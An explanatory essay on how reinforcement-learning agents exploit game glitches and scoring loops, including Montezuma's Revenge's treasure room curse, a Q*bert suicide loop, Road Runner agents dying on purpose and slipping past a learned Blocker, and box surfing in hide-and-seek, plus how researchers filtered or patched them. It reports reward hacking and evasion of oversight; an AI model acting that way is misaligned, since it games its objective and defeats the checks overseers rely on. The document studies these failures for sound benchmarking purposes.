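Salimans and Chen trained their agent on a single recorded game, which scored 71,500 points. They had made the recording with a tool that let them rewind the game and correct mistakes, so it was in effect a tool-assisted run. The agent started near the end of the recording. Whenever at least 20 percent of its attempts did as well as the recording from that point on, the software moved the starting point a little earlier, until the agent was playing from the beginning.

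The finished agent scored 74,500 points in about 12 minutes, beating the recording by picking up more diamonds. At 4 minutes 25 seconds in the published video, a key the agent has already taken reappears, and the agent uses it to take a new route.

OpenAI's *Learn RL policies on Atari by resetting from a demonstration* (2018), the notes released with the code, attributed the key's return to "a flaw in the emulator". In their December paper, Salimans and Chen instead called it a feature of the game that they hadn't known about, in which the key returns after enough time has passed. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) agree in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*. They found that the key in the first room comes back after a long enough delay, and that on some levels the player needs it several times to advance.

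The best evidence for the December explanation is that some levels can't be finished unless the key returns. If only a faulty emulator brought the key back, nobody could finish those levels on a real console, and it is hard to believe that Parker Brothers sold a game like that. Anyone with a console could check whether the key returns by leaving the first room and waiting.

The reported score stayed at 74,500 after the explanation changed. OpenAI's July announcement, *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018), presented that score as better than any previously published result, and the December paper repeated it. TASVideos bans emulator-only tricks, so it would have rejected the run under the original explanation, an emulator flaw. OpenAI evidently didn't see such a flaw as a reason to withhold or qualify a record. The flaw turned out not to exist, so this did no harm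 here.

A better reason for caution is that the agent depended heavily on its inputs arriving exactly as chosen. When Salimans and Chen tested it with sticky actions, at the usual repeat probability of 25 percent, its average score fell to about 10,000 points. When they replaced 1 percent of its choices with random ones, the average was 8,400. When they instead added random waits at the start of the game, most episodes still reached the recording's score. Salimans and Chen mention that human players also do worse when their inputs are disrupted, though the drop is smaller.

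The key returns after a long wait and needs no precise timing, so the fall to 10,000 is not a reason to discount its use. This agent's score of 10,000, rather than 74,500, is the fair comparison with later agents tested under sticky actions.

Some of Mhammedi and Cohan's agents rely much more heavily on the returning key. They go back and forth between the first room and its neighbour until the key reappears, instead of travelling to distant rooms for new keys. This sometimes finishes a level faster, and it produced the highest scores among their best agents. It also suggests that the minimum of 15 rooms holds only for players who use each key once. A speedrunner would call this an exploit, but Mhammedi and Cohan kept the scores.

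### An unnamed bug worth 804,900 points

Garmulewicz, Michalewski and Miłoś (2018), in *Expert-augmented actor-critic for ViZDoom and Montezuma's Revenge*, combined ordinary reward with imitation of 14 expert recordings, all from the first level. They repeated the training six times with their best settings, took the run with the median result, and tested its agent in 100 episodes. The agent averaged 27,052 points and finished the first level 60 percent of the time.

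In some episodes, Garmulewicz and colleagues' agents used what the researchers called an unreported bug. These episodes occasionally scored over 100,000 points, and the best reached 804,900. The researchers left them out of the average and released a video of the bug, but didn't describe it in words.

Leaving them out made a large difference. If just one episode in the hundred had scored 804,900 and the rest had averaged 27,052, the overall average would have been

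$$\frac{99 \times 27{,}052 + 804{,}900}{100} \approx 34{,}830.$$

Two such episodes would have raised the average to about 42,600, higher than any other average in Garmulewicz and colleagues' table comparing their method with others. The average would then have depended mostly on how often the bug occurred. Excluding the episodes was therefore sensible, although the researchers should have reported how many there were.

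The same table's column for maximum scores does include the 804,900, alongside Salimans and Chen's 74,500. A reader who skips the text would conclude that one agent had outplayed the other by a factor of more than ten. Garmulewicz and colleagues had good reason to mention the figure, but they should have labeled it, much as Vice City runners label a time that uses Script Stack Underflow.

### The treasure room curse

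The best-documented glitch turned up in *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019), which tried to solve the game by thorough searching. The method has two phases. In the first, a search program keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, with a route to each. It picks one, restores the emulator to that point and tries random inputs from there. It shrinks the screen to a grey picture of 11 by 8 pixels and counts the situation as new if that picture isn't already in the archive. In the second phase, a neural network learns from the best routes using a version of Salimans and Chen's method.

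Of 100 searches, 57 solved the first level. In 51 of these, the highest-scoring route used a glitch called the treasure room curse. With this glitch, Joe stays in the treasure room instead of falling through the floor, and new jewels keep appearing.

Players already knew about the treasure room curse. Atari Compendium's *Montezuma's Revenge* credits the trick to Enrique Rodriguez and explains how to do it. On entering the treasure room, the player keeps pushing against the right-hand side, where Joe came in, until the music stops. Joe can then collect as many treasures as he likes but can never leave. Atarimania has nearly the same description. Ecoffet and colleagues cite a 2018 list from Atari Compendium, so the curse was public before their paper, though it isn't clear by how many years. These accounts make a fault in the game program likely, but they don't mention which machine the players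 used.

The curse may well be the bug that Garmulewicz and colleagues had seen a few months earlier. Getting from an ordinary score to 804,900 would take nearly 780 jewels, and no other known glitch in the game gives so many points so quickly. If so, players may have known about the bug before AI researchers did.

The design of the search made the curse very easy to find. The trick only requires holding one direction, and the program repeated its previous input 95 percent of the time, so it held each direction for more than a second on average. Once Joe was stuck, the shrunken picture of the room would often have looked the same while the score went up. When the program found a higher-scoring route to the same situation, it replaced the saved route and reset its count of how often it had chosen that situation, which made it more likely to go back there.

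Sticky actions do not prevent a trick like this, because the player is already holding the joystick to the right and repeating that input only helps.

### Filtering out the curse

Ecoffet and colleagues removed the glitched routes "to prevent scores from being inflated" before they trained any network. Their filter is simple. If $\ell(\tau)$ is the level that a route $\tau$ has reached, and $A$ is the set of all routes in one search's archive, the filter keeps $\tau$ only if

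$$\ell(\tau) = \max_{\tau' \in A} \ell(\tau').$$

Once a search has reached level two, the filter drops any route still in level one. That includes every route that triggered the curse there, because Joe can't leave the treasure room. The researchers could therefore remove these routes without counting jewels or recognising the glitch on the screen.

The filter has gaps, although they probably mattered little here. It discards legitimate routes that ended in a lower level. It also keeps a route that triggers the curse in the highest level reached so far, because no other route shows that the level has an exit. Finally, it catches only glitches that trap the player, so a route could use another kind of glitch to collect points, go on to the next level, and still pass the filter.

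The researchers took the best remaining route from each of the 57 successful searches and used 50 of these routes, in five groups of ten, to train five agents. With sticky actions and random waits, these agents averaged 43,763 points, compared with 34,900 for human experts. This is cleaner than dropping glitched episodes after a test, because the agents never learned from glitched play. However, it couldn't recover the effort the searches had spent in the treasure room, and only one of the 100 searches solved the second level.

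The filter applied only to the routes chosen for training. The searches themselves averaged 57,439 points, which almost certainly includes points from the curse. In another experiment in the same paper, routes that solved three whole levels scored between 35,200 and 51,900. Searches that mostly got no further than the second level could hardly have averaged more than that by ordinary play.

In that other experiment, Ecoffet and colleagues gave the search program some knowledge of the game, including which level Joe was in. They multiplied the chance of choosing each situation by

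$$0.1^{\,\ell_{\max} - \ell},$$

where $\ell$ is its level and $\ell_{\max}$ is the highest level reached so far. A situation one level behind was therefore ten times less likely to be chosen, and one two levels behind a hundred times less likely. As soon as the program reached a new level, it had little reason to return to an old treasure room. None of the best routes used the curse, so the researchers didn't need a filter.

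With the time limit removed, the best agent from this experiment scored 18,003,200 points over 1,441 levels, or about 12,500 points a level. The routes it learned from had earned between about 11,700 and 17,300 a level, so the total seems to come from ordinary play rather than from one endless treasure room.

Mhammedi and Cohan dealt with the curse during testing. Their software checks for rewards of exactly 1,000 points and discards the whole episode if 30 or more occur in a row. An agent that triggered the curse just before its time ran out could still keep up to 29,000 undeserved points, but that would rarely happen. The rule's main advantage is that other researchers can apply it to any agent, however they trained it.

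### A score that returns to zero

Two further problems came from ALE. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *First return, then explore*, discovered that the game's score rolls over when it passes a million, as the score in Asterix probably does. Suppose that Joe has 999,900 points and picks up a jewel worth 1,000. He should now have 1,000,900, but the six-digit counter shows 900, and ALE gives the agent a reward of

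$$900 - 999{,}900 = -999{,}000.$$

The correct reward was 1,000, so ALE is wrong by exactly a million. Its total for the episode is wrong by the same amount.

The counter behaves the same way for human players, so the fault is in the interface. Atari Compendium mentions that a player under the treasure room curse can score enough points to roll the counter over at a million.

The effect of a score rollover on training depends on how researchers process rewards. If they clip rewards, the agent receives a reward of −1 instead of +1, which has little effect. But Ecoffet and colleagues scaled rewards in proportion to their size when they trained their final networks, so an agent would have learned that picking up one particular jewel brought a very large penalty.

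The researchers patched the Arcade Learning Environment to keep counting when the game's six-digit score counter rolls over at one million. Their agents, trained on routes found by searches that used knowledge of the game, averaged 1,731,645 points. Without the patch, an episode with that total would have been recorded as 731,645, below the human record of about 1.2 million. The human record is also too large for the counter, so whoever recorded it must have added the missing million, as the patch does for agents.

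Ecoffet and colleagues wrote that no previous work had come anywhere near a score high enough to roll over, which happens at 1 million points. Garmulewicz and colleagues' agent had come close, with 804,900, but only through a bug. If that bug was the treasure room curse, each further jewel would have added 1,000 points, and the 196th would have taken the score from 999,900 to 900.

### Stuck on the last life

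The other ALE problem stopped an agent from reaching the next level while it was on its last life. Ecoffet and colleagues encountered it with a new version of their method, in which the agent returned to earlier situations by playing instead of restoring the emulator. The agent learned to die on purpose to get past hazards or back to a doorway, as speedrunners do in a deathwarp, although the same researchers had called losing a life in this game "a strict waste of time" two years earlier. Dying helped because the game has no penalty for losing a life and Joe reappears where he entered the room.

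The agent often reached the treasure room with no lives to spare and couldn't continue. Ecoffet and colleagues attribute this to ALE's version of the game and say it doesn't happen in the original. They don't trace the cause, but because ALE runs the original program, the most likely cause is the code that decides when the game is over.

The researchers ended the episode at the first death, for this version of the method only. They argue that this avoids the bug without making the game easier. They are right, since the agent has one life where a human player gets several, which makes its average of 97,728 points more impressive. But the rule also stopped the agent from dying deliberately, which was a legitimate trick. The fault was in ALE, and repairing it, as they had done for the score counter, would have let the agent keep the trick.

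### A loop in the middle room

Mhammedi and Cohan found a bug that they believe nobody had documented. Their search program runs many copies of the game side by side. Every few steps it picks the surviving copy with the most points, considering how unfamiliar the situation is only to break ties. It then replaces every copy in which Joe has died with a clone of the one it picked.

The bug occurs in the middle room of each level, which contains a torch and a rolling skull. If Joe is carrying a key when he jumps left from the rope at the right of the room and touches the platform where the skull patrols, the key disappears and the player receives points. Joe can then go back to the first room, wait for the key there to return, and do it again. Since the program always selects the copy with the most points, it would have chosen this loop over any route out of the level.

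A key normally disappears when it opens a door, so the game may be treating the platform as a door. The bug would then be in the game program, but Mhammedi and Cohan don't give a cause or describe a test on a console.

They wrote a detector that checks two things whenever a copy of the game earns points. It first cuts a square of 20 by 20 pixels from a fixed part of the screen and compares it with stored squares from the middle rooms of different levels. If the new square is $c$ and the stored ones are $c_1, c_2, \ldots$, Joe is in the middle room when

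$$\min_k \lVert c - c_k \rVert < \varepsilon,$$

where the bars stand for the ordinary distance between two lists of pixel values and $\varepsilon$ is a small threshold. The detector then looks at the area around the rope in the last four frames. A large change in any pixel from one frame to the next means that Joe has probably just jumped. If both checks succeed, the program marks that copy as dead, as though Joe had lost a life, and soon replaces it with a clone of the winner.

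This rough test is good enough for a search. If Joe happens to earn legitimate points just as he leaves the rope, the program loses one copy out of many and continues from another. The same mistake in a final evaluation would cancel a legitimate score.

The detector fits poorly with Mhammedi and Cohan's claim that their results don't rely on domain-specific knowledge, because it needs stored pictures of one room and knowledge of one particular jump. It never shows the agent where to go, but it keeps the search out of a trap that could have stopped it. A rival method without the detector might get stuck there.

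Some studies don't need these precautions. In work published in October 2026, Lintunen and Machado mention none of the anomalies in the main text. They trained an agent called Wayfarer with sticky actions and averaged its scores over the last tenth of training. In Montezuma's Revenge, it outscored the other agents they compared, but not their human reference player. Ecoffet and colleagues give an average human score of 4,753, far below a million, and a handful of long stays in the treasure room would have pushed Wayfarer's average well above that human average. The middle-room loop is harder to rule out because an agent can use it without finishing a level.

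### Did the decisions follow one principle?

| Anomaly | Where the fault lay | What the researchers did | Reason they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning key | No fault; the game works this way | Kept the score | A feature of the game, which some levels require |
| Unnamed bug worth up to 804,900 points | Unknown; perhaps the treasure room curse | Left it out of the average but listed it as the maximum | None |
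| Treasure room curse (Ecoffet and colleagues) | Probably the game program | Removed glitched routes before training | To avoid inflated scores |
| Treasure room curse (Mhammedi and Cohan) | Probably the game program | Discarded test episodes with 30 jewels in a row | To avoid inflated scores |
| Score rollover | Interface | Patched ALE | ALE misread the score as a huge loss |
| No progress on the last life | ALE, cause untraced | Ended the episode at the first death | The original game doesn't do this |
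| Middle-room loop | Probably the game program | Marked the copy as dead during the search | The loop prevents further exploration |

None of the researchers stated a general principle, but most of their decisions fit the idea that the score should show how far the agent gets through the labyrinth. They removed the curse and the middle-room loop because both give an agent points for staying where it is. They patched the rollover, which hid progress, and worked around the last-life bug, which blocked it. They kept the returning key because it helps an agent finish levels. This principle is reasonable for a test of exploration, and it explains why they excluded the curse even though it probably works on the original cartridge.

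The maximum score of 804,900 and the 57,439 average for the unfiltered searches are poor measures of exploration. The first-death rule removed a trick that helped the agent move through the game.

If researchers accepted whatever the program permits, they would have counted points from the curse, the middle-room loop and the returning key. The best possible score would then depend mainly on how long they let an agent stand in the treasure room. Oddly, they would also have to accept that a jewel collected at 999,900 points lowers the score to 900, because the cartridge's program rolls the score over and the extra million exists only because people have agreed to count it.

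The curse is an unusually clear case for those who judge scores by how the game was meant to be played. The floor is supposed to open after a few seconds, so players can tell from the game itself that Joe shouldn't stay. Agents that pace between two rooms until a key returns are harder to judge. The key is meant to come back, but a game with 24 rooms on its first level was presumably meant to be explored. Mhammedi and Cohan never discuss whether such pacing is legitimate, though their highest scores depend on it.

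If researchers had declared their rules, they could have reported one score with the curse and one without it. They would also have needed a shared test to tell the two apart. The filter in *Go-Explore* depends on an archive that most other methods don't have, and Garmulewicz and colleagues didn't explain how they identified the glitched episodes. The limit of 30 jewels in a row is the closest to a rule everyone could use, but it would need a second clause for the middle room.

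## Scoring loops in games that work as designed

The treasure room curse is plainly a fault, whatever researchers do with its points. In other games, an agent collects points repeatedly under rules that seem to work properly, as the CoastRunners boat did. Console tests can't settle these cases, which depend on what the score is for and often on how long the researchers let the game run.

### Luring Coily off the pyramid

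The blinking platforms were one of two odd solutions to Q\*bert that Chrabaszcz and colleagues found in 2018. In the other, the agent collects some points and then stops trying to finish the first level. It waits until an enemy is right next to it, then jumps off the pyramid. The enemy follows and dies, the agent receives points for the kill, and the cycle repeats.

The researchers explained in two different ways why this doesn't end the game. According to their February preprint, the agent loses a life each time but earns enough points for an extra one. Suppose that a kill pays $p$ points and the game grants a life every $L$ points. Each cycle then changes the number of lives by

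$$\frac{p}{L} - 1$$

on average, so the loop can continue forever only if a single kill pays for a whole life. In the final version, published in July, they write instead that the game doesn't count the jump as a lost life, for some unknown reason, and they call this a known bug.

Human players' accounts support the July explanation. In early March, FujiSkunk described two ways to get endless points on the first level in mckafka99's thread "if you're that bored". Both begin by luring Coily, the snake, to the top cube. In the first, the player hops down the middle of the pyramid, and Coily sometimes leaps to his death instead of following. In the second, the player jumps off the top just as Coily jumps onto it. Coily follows, and the player's death doesn't count. FujiSkunk said the second trick worked every time.

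If the agent really earns back the lives it loses, the loop is an exploit in the speedrunners' sense. If it instead dies without losing a life because of a programming mistake, the loop is a glitch, and Q\*bert isn't quite working as designed. Nobody seems to have traced this kind of death in the code, so the programmer may have meant to spare players who take Coily with them. The points are ordinary, because the game encourages players to lure Coily over the edge by escaping on a floating disc.

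Other agents in the same study chased points in ways that look more like good play. Chrabaszcz and colleagues didn't clip rewards, so large ones counted in full. In Space Invaders, their best agent never missed the valuable mother ship that occasionally crosses the top of the screen. In Alien, an agent picked up an item that made it invincible, then waited where new enemies appear and killed them as they arrived. It couldn't tell when its invincibility ended. The researchers remark that agents behaving this way sometimes neglect the game's main objective. But a human who did either of these things would probably be called a good player, though one with poor timing in Alien.

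### Dying to replay the first level

In Road Runner, a bird flees from a coyote and earns points by eating birdseed and knocking the coyote out. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes a loop that agents were already known to find in this game. If the agent dies at a precise moment on level one, it has to repeat part of the level. An agent that plays level one well and level two badly earns more points by repeating that part than by moving on, so it dies on purpose to stay on level one.

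The loop is a poor strategy even for collecting points, because an agent that mastered level two could score more. Saunders and colleagues call it a local optimum, meaning that small changes to the agent's play lower its score, although a very different way of playing would raise it. Discounting probably contributes, because it meant that points on the far side of a difficult stretch hardly affected what the agent learned. Their Road Runner agent used $\gamma = 0.99$, so a reward 500 decisions away counted for only $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7 percent, of its value.

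The researchers tried to prevent the loop by declaring every death on level one a catastrophe. Two of them took turns as overseers for about four and a half hours of slowed-down play. Whenever the agent was about to die, the overseer substituted a safe action and gave the agent a penalty. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate these interventions for the rest of training.

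The first Blocker kept deaths rare for 16 million frames. Then the agent found another version of the loop, in which it moved along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the coyote. This position looked different from the others in the Blocker's training data, which is presumably why the Blocker didn't stop the agent. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker. The agent died about once every 200 frames without oversight, once every 500 with the faulty Blocker, and once every 10,000 with the corrected one.

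A penalty without blocking also failed to stop the deaths. The researchers made it larger than the total reward the agent could collect in an episode, so that dying would never be worthwhile, but the death rate still didn't seem to be approaching zero. In Pong, they traced a similar problem to forgetting. An agent that avoids a mistake for long enough forgets what it learned about the mistake and has to repeat it to learn again.

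A much simpler defence against the Road Runner loop is to end each training episode at the first death, as some research libraries do. The agent then gains nothing by replaying the level. This might not work for Q\*bert, since software that detects deaths from the number of lives would miss a death that the game doesn't count.

### Kangaroo without the monkeys

In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to climb to her joey at the top of the screen while monkeys punch her and throw coconuts. She earns points by punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching the joey. Toromanoff and colleagues found that their agent learned to collect easy rewards on the first level and never tried to reach the next. Reward clipping may have made this worse by hiding any larger reward for moving on.

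The agent fell into similar loops in Elevator Action, Krull, Tutankham and Bank Heist. In Bank Heist, bonuses reappear when the player changes level, and the agent took the same bonus repeatedly until time ran out, but still scored poorly. In each of these games, the agent found its loop early and repeated it for the rest of training.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) gave agents easier versions of games to test what they had learned. They made these versions by overwriting values in a game's memory while it ran, for example to remove the monkeys and coconuts from Kangaroo. The agents had trained only on the original games, using up to six learning methods per game. Human volunteers practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and the changed version for another 15.

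| Game and change | Agents, original | Agents, changed | Humans, original | Humans, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 6,244 to 14,269 | 0 to 81 | 460 | 2,431 |
| Seaquest: no enemies | 951 to 123,623 | 0 to 1,392 | 2,626 | 12,192 |
| River Raid: shooting restricted | 11,251 to 17,421 | 757 to 1,656 | 2,407 | 13,223 |
| Freeway: cars stand still | 27 to 34 | 0 to 35 | 18 | 36 |

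The agents far outscored the humans in the original Kangaroo, but earned almost nothing when they only had to climb and collect fruit. Blüml and colleagues say the agents put killing enemies before rescuing the child. The Kangaroo scores are consistent with this but don't establish it, because the agents also did badly in modified games where that explanation doesn't apply. In Freeway, a chicken scores by crossing a road and there are no enemies to fight for points, yet four of the six agents scored nothing or nearly nothing once the cars stopped. In Boxing, changing the colour of the player's character cut the agents' scores from between 77 and 99 points to below zero.

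Part of the collapse in Kangaroo could therefore come from an unfamiliar screen. Still, the low scores show that the agents hadn't learned a way to reach the joey that works without monkeys. Toromanoff and colleagues' observations are better evidence for a loop because they come from the unmodified game, where nothing on the screen was new to the agent.

The human gains should also be treated with some caution, because everyone played the changed version last, after practising. But a fivefold improvement in Kangaroo is hard to attribute to half an hour's practice, and it suggests that people understood where they were supposed to go.

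### What a time limit does to a loop

Suppose that ordinary play earns $H$ points before the agent loses its last life, while a loop earns $r$ points a minute for as long as the game runs. After $T$ minutes, the loop is ahead if

$$rT > H.$$

In a hypothetical game, ordinary play earns a total of 20,000 points and a scoring loop earns 200 points a minute. If playing time is limited to five or thirty minutes, the loop earns only 1,000 or 6,000 points and looks like a failure. It matches ordinary play after 100 minutes and reaches 1.2 million points after 100 hours.

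The limit also affects what an agent learns, but how much depends on the training method. A limit thousands of decisions away hardly affects an agent that discounts rewards as heavily as the one in Road Runner. An evolution strategy ranks agents by their score for the whole episode, so a longer limit directly favours any agent that can keep scoring. Chrabaszcz and colleagues kept their limit fixed, whereas OpenAI's version of the method adjusted it during training. They believe the fixed limit steered their search towards agents that do well in long games. It may have helped them find both Q\*bert tricks.

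Toromanoff and colleagues proposed dropping the usual time limit as part of a standard set of conditions called SABER (Standardized Atari Benchmark for general Reinforcement learning). Agents may play for up to 100 hours, in both training and testing, unless they go five minutes without reward. The researchers proposed this mainly because people set their Atari records over several hours, and because strong agents that all survive for thirty minutes finish with almost the same score.

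The five-minute rule deals with bugs that freeze a game, such as the one in BattleZone and a less frequent one in Yars' Revenge. The researchers found both by chance and thought other games were probably affected. A single unhandled freeze can spoil an agent's whole training.

SABER also changes the human comparison. Most papers set 100 percent at the score of one reference player, whom Toromanoff and colleagues regard as a beginner. They replaced this player with the world records listed by Twin Galaxies, a record-keeping site for video games, which had records for 58 of their 61 games. If $a$ is the agent's score, $r$ the score of random play and $w$ the world record, the normalised score is

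$$s = \frac{a - r}{|w - r|}.$$

In Kangaroo, random play earns 54 points, the reference player earned 3,035, and the record is 1,424,600. The best Kangaroo score in the table above, 14,269, is 477 percent of human level on the usual scale and 1 percent on SABER's. An agent that never leaves the first level could therefore pass as superhuman on the usual scale.

The researchers tested Rainbow, a well-known extension of DQN, and their own improved version, Rainbow-IQN, with three limits.

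| Time allowed | Rainbow, median score | Rainbow, records beaten | Rainbow-IQN, median score | Rainbow-IQN, records beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 0 | 2.61% | 0 |
| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 1 | 2.81% | 1 |
| No limit (SABER) | 2.83% | 3 | 3.13% | 4 |

The extra time barely changes the median, presumably because in most games the agent soon dies or gets stuck. It mainly helps in games where the agent can survive indefinitely. Rainbow-IQN was still scoring after 100 hours in Atlantis, Defender and Asteroids, three of the four games in which it beat the record. No human can play for four days without sleep, so these wins are partly due to endurance.

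SABER does not stop scoring loops. An agent that collects one bonus every four minutes never triggers the five-minute rule and can continue for 100 hours. SABER also forbids ending training episodes when a life is lost, on the grounds that this gives the agent game-specific knowledge. That reason is fair, but the ban rules out the simple defence against the Road Runner loop.

Later researchers can use SABER's human records without adopting its time limit, and thirty minutes is still a common limit. *Learnable Behavior Control* (Fan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) reports that its agents beat 24 of the human records, six times as many as Rainbow-IQN did. The two counts are comparable only if both sets of agents had the same time to play.

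### How players rule out farming

Arcade players call the endless collection of safe points leeching, or point farming. If a sequence of inputs returns the game to the same situation with $p$ more points, repeating it $n$ times adds $np$ points, and there is no highest possible score unless the time or the counter runs out. This spoils a score contest because the winner is whoever is willing to go on longest.

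TASVideos has this rule for score attacks: "Infinite scoring loops that delay completion are not allowed." A player may still spend a long time on a bonus that eventually runs out. The loops in Road Runner and Kangaroo would break the rule, and so would the one in Q\*bert, whether or not it depends on a bug. Shooting every mother ship in Space Invaders would be allowed, as long as the player doesn't delay clearing the screen to wait for more.

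The rule depends on what counts as completion, and many Atari games have no ending. For these, TASVideos lets a run stop at points such as the end of one full cycle of levels or when the score reaches the game's maximum. A loop can then be the quickest way to finish. The 2014 Seaquest run used such a loop, in which one collision repeated endlessly, and TASVideos objected to the emulator fault, not the repetition.

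Researchers could borrow the idea by changing SABER's rule from five minutes without reward to five minutes without reaching a new level. They would then have to define progress separately for each game, which takes the kind of game-specific knowledge that SABER tries to avoid. Without such a rule, an agent that farms points may be compared with human records set under a ban on farming, which belong in a different category.

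### Strategy or failed objective?

A person told to score as many points as possible would be foolish to abandon a safe loop that earns many. FujiSkunk noted that the more reliable Q\*bert trick scores points faster, which is a good reason for such a player to use it. People who accept whatever the program permits would judge an agent the same way.

This defence doesn't cover the loops in Road Runner and Bank Heist. Those agents were asked to score points and could have scored more by playing differently, so they failed by that measure, whatever one thinks the purpose of the games is.

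Loops that earn more than ordinary play, like the one in CoastRunners, are harder to classify. It depends on whether the people who use the score would value the hundredth repetition as much as the first. In a timed contest for points they would, so the loop is a strategy. If the score is meant to show how well an algorithm learns to play, the later repetitions have no such value, because once the agent has learned the loop, its score rises in proportion to the time allowed and the extra points give no more information about the algorithm.

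Researchers can therefore judge the same behaviour differently without either side being wrong. Chrabaszcz and colleagues compared how well two methods search for points, so the baiting loop in Q\*bert counts as a modest success for their method. Toromanoff and colleagues wanted to know how far agents are from the best human players. For that purpose, an agent that stays on the first level of Kangaroo has failed, however many points it collects there.

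Readers can only make this judgment if they know that an agent was looping, and they can't tell that from a final score. Toromanoff and colleagues recorded scores at five and thirty minutes, and comparing the two gives a rough test. If the thirty-minute score is about six times the five-minute score, the agent is probably either repeating itself or surviving with little trouble, and somebody should watch it play.

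## Faults in physics engines and in games that can be patched

An Atari cartridge does not change, so researchers who see a strange score can check the emulator against the original console. Many agents play in environments that have no fixed original. Researchers may have built the environment themselves, a company may still be updating the game, or a neural network may have learned to imitate it. The people training the agent can often remove a trick from these environments, so they have to decide whether to allow it.

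### Hide-and-seek with boxes and ramps

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams of agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek. They built the arena in MuJoCo, a physics engine that calculates how simulated objects move and collide. Agents could push boxes, ramps and loose walls and lock them in place. A game lasted 240 steps, and the seekers couldn't move for the first 96. After that, the hiders received +1 at each step if they were all out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. Neither team received a reward for touching objects.

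The agents went through six stages, which Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* dates by the number of games played. At first the hiders only ran and the seekers only chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders built shelters from boxes and walls. After another 75 million, the seekers were pushing ramps up to the shelters and climbing in. Within 10 million more, the hiders learned to move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there.

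None of this surprised the researchers, who suspected that the agents had finished learning. But after almost 390 million games, the seekers began bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing the ramp, stepping onto the box and riding it to the shelter. OpenAI called this box surfing. By 458 million games, the hiders were locking all the boxes before building anything.

A person who stands on a box can't drag it along, because every push forward on the box also pushes the person's feet backward. The simulated agents don't have this problem. Dharna and colleagues quote OpenAI's explanation that agents move by applying a force to themselves, whether or not they are on the ground. If an agent of mass $m_a$ holds on to a box of mass $m_b$ while a force $F$ acts on it, then, ignoring friction, both accelerate at

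$$a = \frac{F}{m_a + m_b},$$

although nothing outside the pair pushes back. Dharna and colleagues call this a bug in the physics simulator. It seems fairer to blame the simple method of movement that the researchers chose, since MuJoCo only calculated what followed from it.

In another trick, hiders learned to exploit a fault in the engine itself by pushing a ramp into a corner of the arena at just the right angle, so that it went through the wall and the seekers could no longer use it. Packt Hub, a technology news site, lists two more surprises: seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle, and hiders sometimes picked up a box and ran away with it forever.

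### Which tricks the researchers kept

| Trick | Likely source | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| Box surfing | How agents move | Kept it and counted it as a stage |
| Pushing ramps through walls | Contact physics | Reported it; in a simpler arena, penalised taking objects outside |
| Launching off ramps | Probably contact physics | Reported it |
| Running away forever | An arena without limits | Penalised agents for leaving |

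Agents lost 10 points for leaving a square 18 metres wide. If the penalty applies at every step, as the other rewards do, a hider who stays out of sight beyond the square loses a net 9 points a step. A single penalty of 10 wouldn't have been enough, because a hider who ran away at once could still collect up to 144 points over the rest of the game. According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers also put walls around the arena.

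Keeping a trick as long as the other team can counter it would explain most of these decisions. The hiders found a way to counter box surfing, which gave the researchers their sixth stage. When the hiders never stopped running, the contest ended because the seekers had no way to respond.

By that rule, pushing ramps through the wall is a worse trick than box surfing. The boxes are too high to climb without a ramp, so if the hiders had reliably got rid of every ramp, the seekers would have had no way onto a box and the last two stages might never have appeared.

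Unlike the programmers of old cartridge games, the designers of this game were available to say what they had intended, but they gave two different answers about box surfing. Bowen Baker told Quanta Magazine that nobody had expected it but that it was "exciting" when it happened. The paper's discussion lists it among "unwanted behaviors".

Both judgments make sense because they serve different purposes. The researchers wanted to show that competition keeps producing new strategies, and box surfing is good evidence for that. They also hoped the method would lead to skills that matter in the physical world, where a robot could not move a box while standing on it. Baker told Engadget, in *OpenAI experiment proves that even bots cheat at hide-and-seek*, that such discoveries suggest AI may one day solve problems that people can't. Using a ramp to climb over a wall is weak evidence for this, while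 shoving the ramp through the wall mainly shows that the agents searched the simulator thoroughly.

### Changing the world or changing the reward

The hide-and-seek researchers used both walls and penalties. A wall is meant to make an escape impossible, while a penalty only lowers the agent's reward for escaping. Penalties are usually easier to add, but they can fail, as they did with the deliberate deaths in Road Runner.

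The StarCraft II battles that Dharna and colleagues describe needed two repairs. At first, the researchers rewarded agents for the hit points and shield points they removed from enemies. Some enemies have shields that recover over time. Killing an enemy with $h$ hit points and $s$ shield points gives a reward of $h + s$, but each full shield recovery makes another $s$ points available. The agents learned to wait for the shields to recover and shoot them down again.

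Without the reward for damage, agents ran away and left the fighting to the game's built-in computer player. The researchers then changed the boundary of the agents' area so that the built-in player couldn't take over. Dharna and colleagues classify this as a flaw in the environment because of how it was fixed, and say they would have called it a flaw in the reward if the researchers had penalised the handover instead.

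Sometimes it is clearly better to change the reward than to patch the game. In Pokémon Red, a researcher named Whidden rewarded an agent for reaching screens unlike those it had already seen, to encourage it to explore. The agent stayed in the first town, where moving water, flowers and passers-by kept producing slightly new pictures. These animations were not bugs. Whidden raised the amount by which a screen had to differ to earn a reward, and the agent moved on.

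Either repair creates a different test, so researchers who alter their own arenas should name the version behind each score, as speedrunners do.

### False successes in Minecraft and NetHack

Researchers who use a commercial game may be able to change only the software around it. OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play Minecraft, a building and survival game, by first having it imitate a huge collection of online videos and then rewarding it for obtaining items. Dharna and colleagues describe a glitch in the game's recipe book. If a player clicks on an item and closes the inventory before the crafting grid fills, the item appears in the inventory even though the player never made it and can't use it.

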